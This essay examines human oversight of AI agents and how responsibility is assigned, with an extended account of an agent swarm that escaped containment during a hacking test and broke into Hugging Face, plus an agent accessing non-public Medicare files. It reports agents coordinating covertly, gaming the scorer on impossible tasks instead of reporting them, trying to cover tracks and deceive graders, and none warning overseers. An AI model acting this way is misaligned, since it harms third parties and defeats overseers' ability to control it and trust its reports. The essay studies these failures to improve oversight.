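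Errors that give no sign of a problem are probably the least likely to be corrected. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, agents usually ignored an unsupported claim but almost never dropped one that came from their instructions. A separate program compared each claim with those already confirmed and could send messages back for correction. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

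Using different models might reduce the risk that all the agents share a blind spot. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web research test. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. The scores measure tasks solved, so a mixed team might still make fewer identical mistakes, but it could also solve fewer tasks.

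None of these experiments included people who passed the agents' output on to others. There is evidence that people take fluent writing and references as signs of accuracy, so they probably do spread errors this way, but that evidence cannot show how often.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) at the same time. Two people from METR carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

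The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, and meant each agent to work alone without internet access. But Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in May, on an internal service that supplied them with software. By late May, some had found a way onto the internet.

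The agents' activity caused an outage of the service in early July. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* reports that security staff investigated, fixed the weakness and rebuilt the service, which removed the agents' messages. They then resumed the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers did not grasp the wider implications of what they had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

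The outage was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, but the staff seem to have treated it mainly as a software fault. Once the service was running again, the repair appeared to have worked, much as the clerk's accounts appear correct when the totals agree. The communication between isolated agents called for a different response from the usual one to an outage.

On 8 July, an agent set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. More than 50 agents found it within hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later,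 OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

The detection delay depends on when one starts counting. Hugging Face stopped the agents five days after the new message board appeared. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible 13 days after the board appeared, and about two months after the first notes in May. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, raised the alarm before OpenAI, which was supposed to be overseeing the agents.

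The message board worked as a shared memory. When one agent posted login details it had found for Hugging Face, the others could use them without repeating the search. Agents also delegated work to each other, and the recipients often delegated parts of it again. METR found that one agent had issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents whose records METR sampled had received work that originated with that agent. This resembles Xie and colleagues' finding that errors spread furthest from a supervisor, although nobody had appointed this agent to supervise.

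Training may have spread the behaviour too. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* describes an earlier training run in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software but copied a hidden reference version instead. Training rewarded the copying because the answer was correct. Rewards change the model, so every agent running on it can learn to do the same. OpenAI thinks training also reinforced the use of the internal service for leaving messages, which probably made it easier for the agents to think of a message board during the test.

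### Why the break-in was more than an error

The accounts agent misreads a refund while doing the job the firm gave it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got around limits the company had placed on them and entered another company's systems without permission. Their conduct was unauthorised, even though each technical step may have worked exactly as intended.

OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were practically impossible, which gave the agents a motive to cheat. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere or tried to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution, instead of reporting that they could not solve the tasks. Mint reports that they also researched how to cover their tracks and tried to deceive the graders, although these attempts did not alter the final logs that human reviewers saw. Reviewers who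 knew to look for the evidence could still have found it there.

Early accounts were less critical of the models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI saw no malicious intent and thought the models were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Later evidence of concealment makes this account look incomplete but doesn't contradict it, because an agent can break rules to pass a test without aiming to do damage.

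Even with 1,200 agents, an overseer cannot count on one of them to report the others. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer on huggingface.wtf based on METR's data, counts at least 20 agents whose reasoning raised the question of whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three that considered warning people. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn anyone.

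The case is weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes spread. The agents had reduced safeguards and were taking a hacking test, and most of the malicious activity came from an unreleased model, with only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is much better evidence of how problems are discovered late, because people had found part of the problem and fixed it without understanding it.

According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, gave the investigators only a few days in its offices and restricted them to the week of the attack. What is known about May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI. METR analysed the records partly with models similar to those involved in the incident, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that this analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning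 and called it "very credulous". Similar models may be swayed by the same arguments, which is a reason not to rely on copies of a model to check one another.

### Tight coupling and the time to intervene

In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why accidents happen in systems such as nuclear power plants, even when people try hard to be safe. In complex systems, small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, each event leads quickly to the next, leaving people little time to stop and work out what is happening. A loosely coupled system can have just as many faults, but people have time to deal with them one by one.

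The accounts are loosely coupled if the clerk has all morning to check them before the reminders go out, and tightly coupled if billing starts automatically as soon as the agent finishes. The agent may make the same error in both cases, but the clerk can correct it before it reaches a customer only in the first case. Passi and Singh similarly argue that because agents in general act fast and across many connected systems, people have to intervene while a departure from the plan is still small.

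Speed also limits how much an overseer can understand. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Spread evenly over 48 hours, 17,000 events is about one every ten seconds, too fast for a person to follow each one. Someone could still have cut off the agents' access without understanding everything, if they had noticed something was wrong and had the authority to act.

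The incident also had the kind of unexpected interaction that Perrow described. OpenAI provided the internal service as part of the agents' containment, so that they could install software without open access to the internet. The agents used it both to communicate with each other and to escape. Perrow's theory explains why there was so little time to stop the agents once they had broken the rules, but not why they broke them, since the accidents he describes can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

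Perrow thought serious accidents were practically inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Other researchers disagree and point to organisations that have run hazardous technology for years with few accidents. The dispute matters less for many uses of AI agents than for a nuclear plant, because firms can often choose how tightly to couple the work. For example, a firm can usually hold a payment reminder until the afternoon, whereas an operator can't pause a chemical reaction to think. The firm loses some of the speed it bought the agent for, and the delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for errors.

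## How responsibility becomes obscured

Suppose the firm holds its payment reminders until the afternoon, but nobody uses the extra time to check for errors. A reminder reaches a customer who owes nothing, and she asks who is responsible. The clerk says the agent misread the refunds. The clerk's manager says the clerk approved the accounts. The company that built the agent says it told buyers, in its terms of use, to review the output. All of them may be telling the truth, because "responsible" has several meanings and each uses the one that suits them.

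### Four senses of responsibility

People are causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. They have role responsibility if preventing it was part of their job. They deserve blame if they should have acted differently and could have. They are legally liable if a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay.

| Sense | Question | Likely answer in the accounts case |
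|---|---|---|
| Cause | What helped to bring the reminder about? | The agent's misreading, the clerk's approval and the billing program |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The clerk's, for checking the accounts, and her manager's, for arranging the check |
| Blame | Who should have acted differently, and could have? | It depends on what each of them knew and could do |
| Legal liability | Who may have to pay? | Probably the firm, even if the clerk made the mistake |

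The party that causes harm, the party to blame for it and the party that must answer for it are often different. A captain answers for a ship even while asleep, and an employer may have to pay for an accident that a careful employer could not have prevented. An AI agent can cause harm, but few philosophers would blame today's agents for it, because they doubt that an agent can understand that it has done wrong or answer for it.

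Arguments about agents go wrong when someone shifts from one sense of "responsible" to another. A manager who says that the clerk "was responsible for the accounts" is describing her job. To conclude that she is to blame for an error in them, he would also have to show that she could have caught it.

A person can also feel responsible, or not, regardless of whether they are. The feeling matters for oversight because it may prompt someone to open the bank's file on a quiet morning.

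### What people feel while a machine works

*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (Titah, 2024), published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that companies concentrate on legal and moral responsibility and overlook people's sense of responsibility, which AI can weaken. The article takes this distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom a sense of responsibility involves thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to oneself and others.

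One of the studies behind the article examined what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. The more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to maintain the situation awareness they would need. They generally accepted responsibility for operating it, but their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over. Titah infers that many users may feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene. This goes beyond the result, since these drivers said they accepted responsibility, and the study measured their intentions, not their actions. A note on the article describes the work as research in progress.

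In related experiments for a doctoral thesis, *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation* (Tkiouat, 2024), one of Titah's collaborators surveyed 1,665 drivers in Quebec whose cars could keep their lane and adjust their own speed. Drivers with a stronger sense of agency were less likely to use these systems when not alert, so the feeling did seem to matter here. Drivers who trusted the system more also rated their own situation awareness higher, the opposite of what the article reports, but these ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

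Tkiouat also tested 30 people in a driving simulator. Some monitored the automated car for long stretches without ever taking over, while others monitored it for shorter stretches, each followed by a turn at driving. When the car later asked everyone to take over, those who had only monitored needed 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for the others. All participants lost merit points, which affected their pay, for any accident or traffic violation, even while the car was driving itself. Holding people responsible for the outcome therefore did not remove the effect of passive monitoring. It may still have helped, but there was no group without the penalty for comparison. The groups differed both in how long they monitored and in whether they drove afterwards, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

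The clearest evidence that people feel less control when an artificial agent can also act comes from a much simpler task. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports two online experiments by Le, Burke and Bayliss. In the first, 123 people had to stop a shape from growing before it turned red and cost them points. They rated their own control over the outcome lower when an artificial partner called Bobby could also stop the shape than when they worked alone. In the second, 102 people did the same task, and the drop disappeared when Bobby could only watch.

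An indirect measure gave the opposite result. People usually perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, and psychologists treat this as a sign of agency. The time seemed even shorter when Bobby was active. The researchers think people unconsciously keep closer track of their own actions when someone else might also act. The slider measured how much control people felt, which is close to responsibility but not the same. Nobody worked with a human partner, so the experiments cannot show whether software has a weaker or stronger effect than a colleague. The results do fit Skitka's earlier finding that students who felt they could leave monitoring to an automated aid made more errors.

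### Whom people blame afterwards

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as unfairly turning down loan applicants. The story did not say which member was at fault. Participants rated the human's responsibility between 7 and 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI.

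This happened even when participants imagined being that human themselves. In the experiment that compared the two viewpoints, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 when they worked with an AI and 45.3 when they worked with a person. For somebody else in the same position, the ratings were 64.1 and 55.1. Participants assigned less responsibility to themselves than to others, but working with an AI raised both ratings by about the same amount.

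The best-supported explanation was that participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions. If so, the effect might shrink as agents come to seem more independent. The effect also need not be a bias, because someone who thinks software cannot bear responsibility can hold only the human team member responsible. The experiments used imagined loan decisions, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance.

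Giving people a way to step in can also increase the blame they receive. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes research in which people blamed humans more for an AI's mistakes, and the manufacturer and the AI less, when the system had a manual mode. Participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the operator overall. It is reasonable to expect more of someone who has an override if they could have known when to use it. But an operator may also look responsible for not using an override that nobody could have used in time, and should not be blamed for that.

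People can also assign some responsibility to the software, and nobody will answer for that share. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that people gave AI-based driving assistants a share of the responsibility even when they saw the assistants purely as tools, but did not do so for an instrument without AI.

These intuitions can affect court decisions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense. An overseer may therefore feel less in control while an agent works and still face more blame afterwards. No single experiment has followed the same people through both stages, but the clerk could feel that the accounts were mostly the agent's responsibility and later find that everyone else considered them hers.

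### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

Three ideas describe how responsibility can go missing or end up in the wrong place. The first is the responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does, because the maker or user decides how it will behave. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, nobody may have enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

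In the accounts case, there would be a gap in responsibility if nobody could reasonably have prevented the error. For example, the developer might have tested the agent on refunds, the manager might have arranged a sensible check, and the clerk might have carried it out. The error could still have occurred if the bank introduced a new code overnight without telling anyone and the agent misread it in a way that was not visible in any available record.

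In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in its software, design, testing and reporting.

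The accounts would be a case of many hands if the developer had never tested the agent on refunds, the IT department had left out the note about the bank's codes, the manager had cut the refund total to shorten the summary, and the clerk had approved the accounts in a hurry. Any one of them might have prevented the reminders, and each can correctly point out that the others might have too. Each may still be to blame for the whole failure rather than for only a quarter of it, as are two people who each forget to lock the same door.

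Here the problem is finding out who did what. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* describes how airlines such as Air France and KLM investigate automation-related failures with panels of people from several disciplines. Such a panel could help the firm with its refunds, but it would find nobody to blame if everyone had taken reasonable care.

Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposite mistake, in which one person receives too much of the blame. Her 2019 paper, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, describes a human who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in a moral crumple zone a person takes the blame and the system's reputation is protected. Her cases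 include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators and pilots than on the design of the systems they had to work with.

The term "crumple zone" describes a mismatch between blame and control. It applies to the clerk if her summary showed only totals, she had no authority to change the agent, and the firm disciplines her because her name is on the approval. It does not apply if she ignored a clear warning about the refunds. Anyone using the term has to know how much control the person had, because a careless employee can also claim to be a scapegoat.

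A crumple zone can hide the other two problems. Once the firm has someone to blame, it has less reason to ask why the refund total was left out of the summary, or whether anyone could have caught the error. The next clerk then gets a summary with the same omission.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Supporters of the responsibility gap have a serious argument, which applies to a weakly overseen agent as follows:

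1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough knowledge of what was happening and enough control over it.
2. The overseer had neither.
3. The developer and the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, neither chose the harmful act nor foresaw it.
4. The agent itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and no one else was involved. But the premises are easier to accept if we look only at the moment of the error. The clerk did not know about the refunds on Tuesday morning, but that does not settle whether she should have known. If she had skipped the training on comparing refund totals, or switched the comparison off because it annoyed her, her ignorance would be partly her own doing. ACSH describes a similar principle in criminal law, which holds people accountable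 if they willingly put themselves in the situation that led to an offence, so a drunk driver cannot escape blame by saying that he was too drunk to steer.

The premise about the deployer makes a similar mistake. The firm's manager chose to run the agent overnight and let its output reach customers after a glance at a total, even though she did not choose to charge customers for their refunds. She is responsible if she could have foreseen that the agent would sometimes misread an entry and that nobody would notice, even if she did not foresee this particular error. People seem to reason this way about driverless cars. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held occupants responsible for accidents because they expected occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using the car, not because they thought occupants had greater control over the driving.

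This reply can be taken too far. Everyone knows that software sometimes fails, so if foreseeing "some error or other" were enough, anyone who used a spreadsheet would be to blame for whatever went wrong with it. The manager is to blame only if she also left out a precaution worth taking. Comparing two refund totals would have taken a few minutes a day and could have prevented dozens of false reminders, so leaving it out looks careless. It would be harder to criticise her for not hiring a second clerk to match every payment by hand, which would have cost as much as the agent saved.

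Deployers also have more control than the argument suggests. The firm could not choose the agent's individual actions, but it chose nearly all the conditions that determined whether an error would matter. It decided which files the agent could open, whether it could post entries without permission, when billing started, what the summary showed and how much other work the clerk had. The developer likewise decided what the agent would do when it met an unfamiliar code.

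The law can also require someone to pay without deciding that anyone is to blame. Employers are commonly liable for mistakes their employees make at work, and manufacturers for injuries that defective products cause. Nissenbaum recommended that software producers face strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. They mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a customer who only received a rude letter.

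Liability without fault gives a victim with a valid claim someone to claim from and gives companies a reason to prevent harm. It doesn't refute the argument, because the conclusion was about blame. A customer who gets £50 may still want an explanation or an apology from someone who did wrong, and she can't get one if nobody did.

The remaining gap is therefore fairly small, covering harms that nobody should have foreseen and that occurred after everyone took reasonable precautions. Such harms also happen without AI, and people call them accidents. Matthias could answer that delegation makes them more common. When the clerk matched the payments by hand, at least one person looked at each refund and decided what it meant. With an agent, there may be no such person. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect more true gaps as agents take over work that is harder to check. But Nyilasy and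 colleagues mention another possibility, which the philosopher Kiener calls responsibility abundance, where several parties could plausibly be held responsible and there is no clear way to choose between them. On the facts most firms would face, the accounts case looks more like responsibility abundance.

### When a reviewer is culpable

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that whether automation bias excuses or condemns a reviewer depends on what she did with the evidence. In weak automation bias, she follows the system without checking easily available evidence against it. In strong automation bias, she looks at that evidence and follows the system anyway.

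A clerk shows the weak form if she approves the accounts without opening the bank's file. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this negligent when the stakes are high, because she ought to have taken more care. She shows the strong form if she opens the file, sees that the agent has charged 12 customers who actually received refunds, and still approves the accounts because the agent is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues call this deference, meaning that she treats the agent's judgment as more credible than her own simply because it comes from the agent.

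They also think deference is wrong because people keep a human in the loop for serious decisions so that someone will consider the case and be able to justify the result. A reviewer who says "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has explained why they trust the system in general but hasn't justified this decision. They suggest that such an error is more troubling than the same error by a system with full authority to act alone. One could reply that customers mostly care whether the decision is right, so following the agent may be the responsible choice if it is more accurate than the reviewer.

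Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI system can be reasonable, especially when the system is much better than people at something they cannot verify. But they deny that low confidence in one's own judgment always excuses it. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he is not sure. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data includes too few gig workers, but he follows its rating because the AI has served him well. In doing so, he ignores a specific reason to distrust the rating in this case.

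That example is convincing because of what the officer knew. The experimental evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues cite is less useful for deciding whom to blame. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, experts replaced their own estimate with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 of the answers and turned 38 that had been correct into errors. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But an expert who changed her mind did not know which group her case would fall into, so the same choice would be sensible or biased depending on how it turned out. Counting errors this way is therefore a poor way to judge a person, though it may be a fair measure of a group's trust in a system.

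Organisations can also lead people to defer to a system they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because it lowered their own professional risk. They also describe doctors in the United States who may face sanctions if they prescribe against the scores of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system. These judges, lawyers and doctors may still be wrong to follow a bad recommendation, but whoever set the penalties shares the responsibility. Telling them about automation bias would not change much.

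### A reviewer with 36 seconds

Suppose a company gives a reviewer 100 of an agent's actions to approve every hour, which leaves her an average of at most 36 seconds for each. If she approves a payment to the wrong supplier, and the evidence of the error was in a file she could have opened, it is unclear whether she was negligent.

If opening the file and comparing two names takes ten seconds, the approver could probably have checked properly. If a proper check takes three minutes, an hour's approvals would take five hours to check, and nobody could have checked them all. Jovchevski and colleagues say that evidence has to be accessible in practice as well as in principle. When workload or bad design makes it unreasonably hard to reach, a mistake does not count as automation bias, and so does not count as the negligence associated with its weak form.

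Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to the most serious case they discuss. According to reports they cite, Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had proposed during the Gaza war. The researchers argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths cannot be attributed to automation bias and are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. This shifts attention from the person who approved a target to the people who decided how approvals would work.

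The company's part is easy to miss. Suppose the reviewer handles 800 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 36 seconds, and one action in 200 contains an error. At that pace she catches one of the day's four errors, while at three minutes per action she would catch three. The pace therefore lets through two extra errors a day. But someone who investigates one of the three errors she missed can say at most that she would have had a two in three chance of catching it with more time, so each failure looks as if it could have been her fault. The company's contribution becomes clear only when someone adds up the failures and compares them with the workload.

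A quota of 100 actions an hour leaves a reviewer 36 seconds for each, but it doesn't excuse everything she approves. If the first line of an action showed that it would delete the customer database, 36 seconds was enough time to notice. If she chose the pace herself so that she could go home early, she is responsible for the lack of time. And if her approval states that she has reviewed each action in full, she is signing a statement she knows to be false.

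What she should do depends on her position. She can tell her manager that the checks are not real, which makes it much harder to blame her for later errors. The Straits Times mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. A senior engineer may be able to refuse a change she has had no time to read. A temporary worker who refuses may lose the job to someone who will approve the same 100 actions.

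### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses several of these problems by placing duties on organisations. Article 14 requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

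Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties match fairly closely the knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention that Passi and Singh consider necessary. They are weakest on time, because neither article sets a minimum time for each decision. One could argue that a reviewer with 36 seconds lacks the "necessary support", but a company could dispute that. The duty on automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since a similar warning reduced only one of the two kinds of error among Skitka's students.

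The two articles place duties on providers and deployers and do not make individual overseers liable for every error they miss. At least on paper, this helps to counter the moral crumple zone. A deployer that gave the job to an untrained clerk with no authority would itself have broken the rules, regardless of what the clerk approved.

Many uses of agents fall outside these rules. Reconciling a firm's accounts is probably not high-risk, but it might become so if the agent also assessed individual customers' creditworthiness, which the Act lists as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products that its safety laws already cover to August 2028. Until then, people harmed by such a system have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence and data protection, and an overseer who is blamed cannot point to her employer's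 breach of Article 26.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He argues that these policies can also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When that decision is wrong, the agency can blame the person instead of itself or the company that sold the algorithm.

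Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) sees the same danger in newer American frameworks for public-sector AI, such as those in Maryland and Texas, which include human review. His research found that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. Those who had come to rely on a system were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later went wrong. Agencies like direct answers because they save time, but such answers could also weaken the review that was supposed to justify using the system, leaving an official responsible on paper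 without examining much.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that human review sometimes works. Doctors, for example, corrected most of the significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition. A rule that names an overseer also gives that person standing to complain, and the AI Act requires her employer to train and support her. Without the rule, the agency might run the same system with nobody watching. Officials who decide without AI also make mistakes, so a demand for proof could keep out an imperfect system that was still better than what it would replace.

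These replies are good arguments for keeping reviewers, but Green does not propose removing them. He objects to assuming that a system is acceptable because it has a reviewer, and on that he seems right. An agency can test whether review works by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch, as *Looks Fine to Me* did. An agency that has not done this doesn't know whether its review is a safeguard. Green's remedy is harder to apply to private companies, because their decisions to buy agents are not put to a vote. His evidence also predates modern agents and mostly concerns systems that advised an official, who still had to act before anything happened.

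### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access became known in August, the Australian government was notified in September, and a hearing followed in October.

Here too, who is responsible depends on which of the four senses is meant. The agent's actions caused the access. OpenAI's role was to oversee its agent, and the portal operator's was to protect the files. If the files were open to anyone who tried the right address, the operator may share responsibility, as in other cases of many hands. If the agent had to get round a barrier, the operator's share is smaller.

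Blame for the access itself depends on what people at OpenAI decided beforehand. An employee who let an agent use the internet without limits on which sites it could probe made a choice that is open to criticism, even if nobody had Medicare in mind. Legal responsibility may be harder to establish, because offences of unauthorised access commonly require that a person meant to get in or knew they had no permission, and the people involved may have done neither. A hearing can still be useful, because those holding it can ask an organisation to explain what happened without first proving that anyone intended it.

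The delay after August is easier to judge. The gap argument depends on nobody having had enough knowledge or control. By then, someone knew what the agent had done, and people decided when to tell the Australian government.

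## Ways to keep oversight effective, and what they cost

An overseer who tries to check everything an agent does will either use up the time the agent saves or check too quickly to notice much. Calibrated oversight means directing human attention to the steps where an error is likely, harmful and hard to reverse, and accepting less scrutiny elsewhere. The accounts clerk might study every refund and every entry with an unfamiliar bank code, while a program confirms the payments whose reference number and amount both match.

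In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should decide which actions people review based on the effect on customers, the value at risk, how easily someone can undo the action and how uncertain it is. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgment, but an agent's work assembling documents within tight permissions may not.

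### What targeting can gain

The overnight agent makes an average of one error a night across its 200 steps. If the clerk reviews every step and catches 40% of errors, 0.60 errors a night go undetected. Suppose instead that she reviews only the riskiest 20 steps, that these contain 60% of the errors, and that she catches 80% of those because she has more time for each step. She then catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 errors a night, and 0.52 go undetected.

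The reviewer lets slightly fewer errors through when she checks only the 20 risky steps than when she checks all 200. At a minute a step, the full review takes 200 minutes. She could spend four minutes on each risky step and finish in 80.

The 40% is an assumption with some basis in *Looks Fine to Me*, but the error rate, the 60% and the 80% are invented. Targeting gains less over the full review if the risky steps contain fewer errors than the firm thinks. At a detection rate of 80%, the gain disappears if those steps hold half of the errors or fewer. If they held only 40%, 0.68 would escape.

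The firm can test its guess by having the clerk review a random 20 of the other 180 steps just as carefully. If the guess is right, she will find an error among them about once a month. If she finds one every week, the firm is targeting the wrong steps. The sample prevents few errors by itself, but a clerk who looked only at refunds would never learn that a new supplier code now causes most of the errors.

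Counting errors gives a rude letter the same weight as a lost payment. A step with a 2% chance of a $100 error loses $2 on average, while one with a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 error loses $50. A clerk reviewing both should check the $50,000 step first, even though it goes wrong far less often.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Choosing the right steps to review doesn't help if the clerk approves them out of habit. Cognitive forcing functions are prompts, delays or withheld information that make people reason before they accept a recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues list several that could suit agents. An overseer might record her own judgment before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For example, the clerk could decide how to post ten refunds before seeing the agent's entries. If she disagrees with the agent, she has to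 find out why, and the firm has a record of who was right.

In the best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), withholding information or making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. This matters because users tend to get rid of prompts that annoy them, as many Claude Code users did.

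Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing may therefore be least effective for reviewers who don't enjoy such thinking, even though they need it most.

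Researchers have started to test cognitive forcing on AI-written plans, but most of the evidence comes from people making one decision at a time with one recommendation. Its expected effect on agent oversight is mostly extrapolated from these studies. A question that makes someone think the first time may get a pasted answer the fiftieth time, so a firm would do better to ask it about three payments a day than about every command.

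The same review of research suggests a less demanding approach. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. Showing the bank's own record of the payment beside the agent's entry meets that condition, because the clerk can compare the two in seconds. If the agent instead writes a paragraph about why it matched the payment, she still has to redo the match to check it.

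### Planting errors to see who catches them

A firm rarely learns what its reviewers miss, so some researchers and consultants recommend planting known errors in the agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors occasionally and sharing the anonymized results with the whole team.

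Airports have long tested baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection. The software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they noticed them. This gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also makes weapons seem less rare, which should help because people are more likely to miss things they rarely find. But the scores only measure how often screeners spot the planted pictures. Nobody can count the real weapons they miss, so years of good scores are weak evidence that the bags are safe.

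Researchers have planted errors in the work of AI agents too, mostly to measure oversight. One was Anthropic's dangerous command, which revealed a weakness that a 97% approval rate could not. The best sign that planted errors can also improve oversight comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their first-round results. Part of that gain may have come from practice, and the experiment could not show whether the gain would last through a month of ordinary work.

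The clerk's firm would need to plant many errors to measure one person's detection rate well. If it planted one a week and she caught eight of the first 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Planting one every night would produce an estimate sooner, but half the errors in her work would be fake, and she might behave differently from someone who expects no planted errors.

Planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If the firm plants only duplicate payments, a clerk who catches them all may still miss misread refunds. Somebody must remove each planted error before the billing program uses it, and the clerk may dismiss a real error as another test.

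### Reviewing plans and finished jobs

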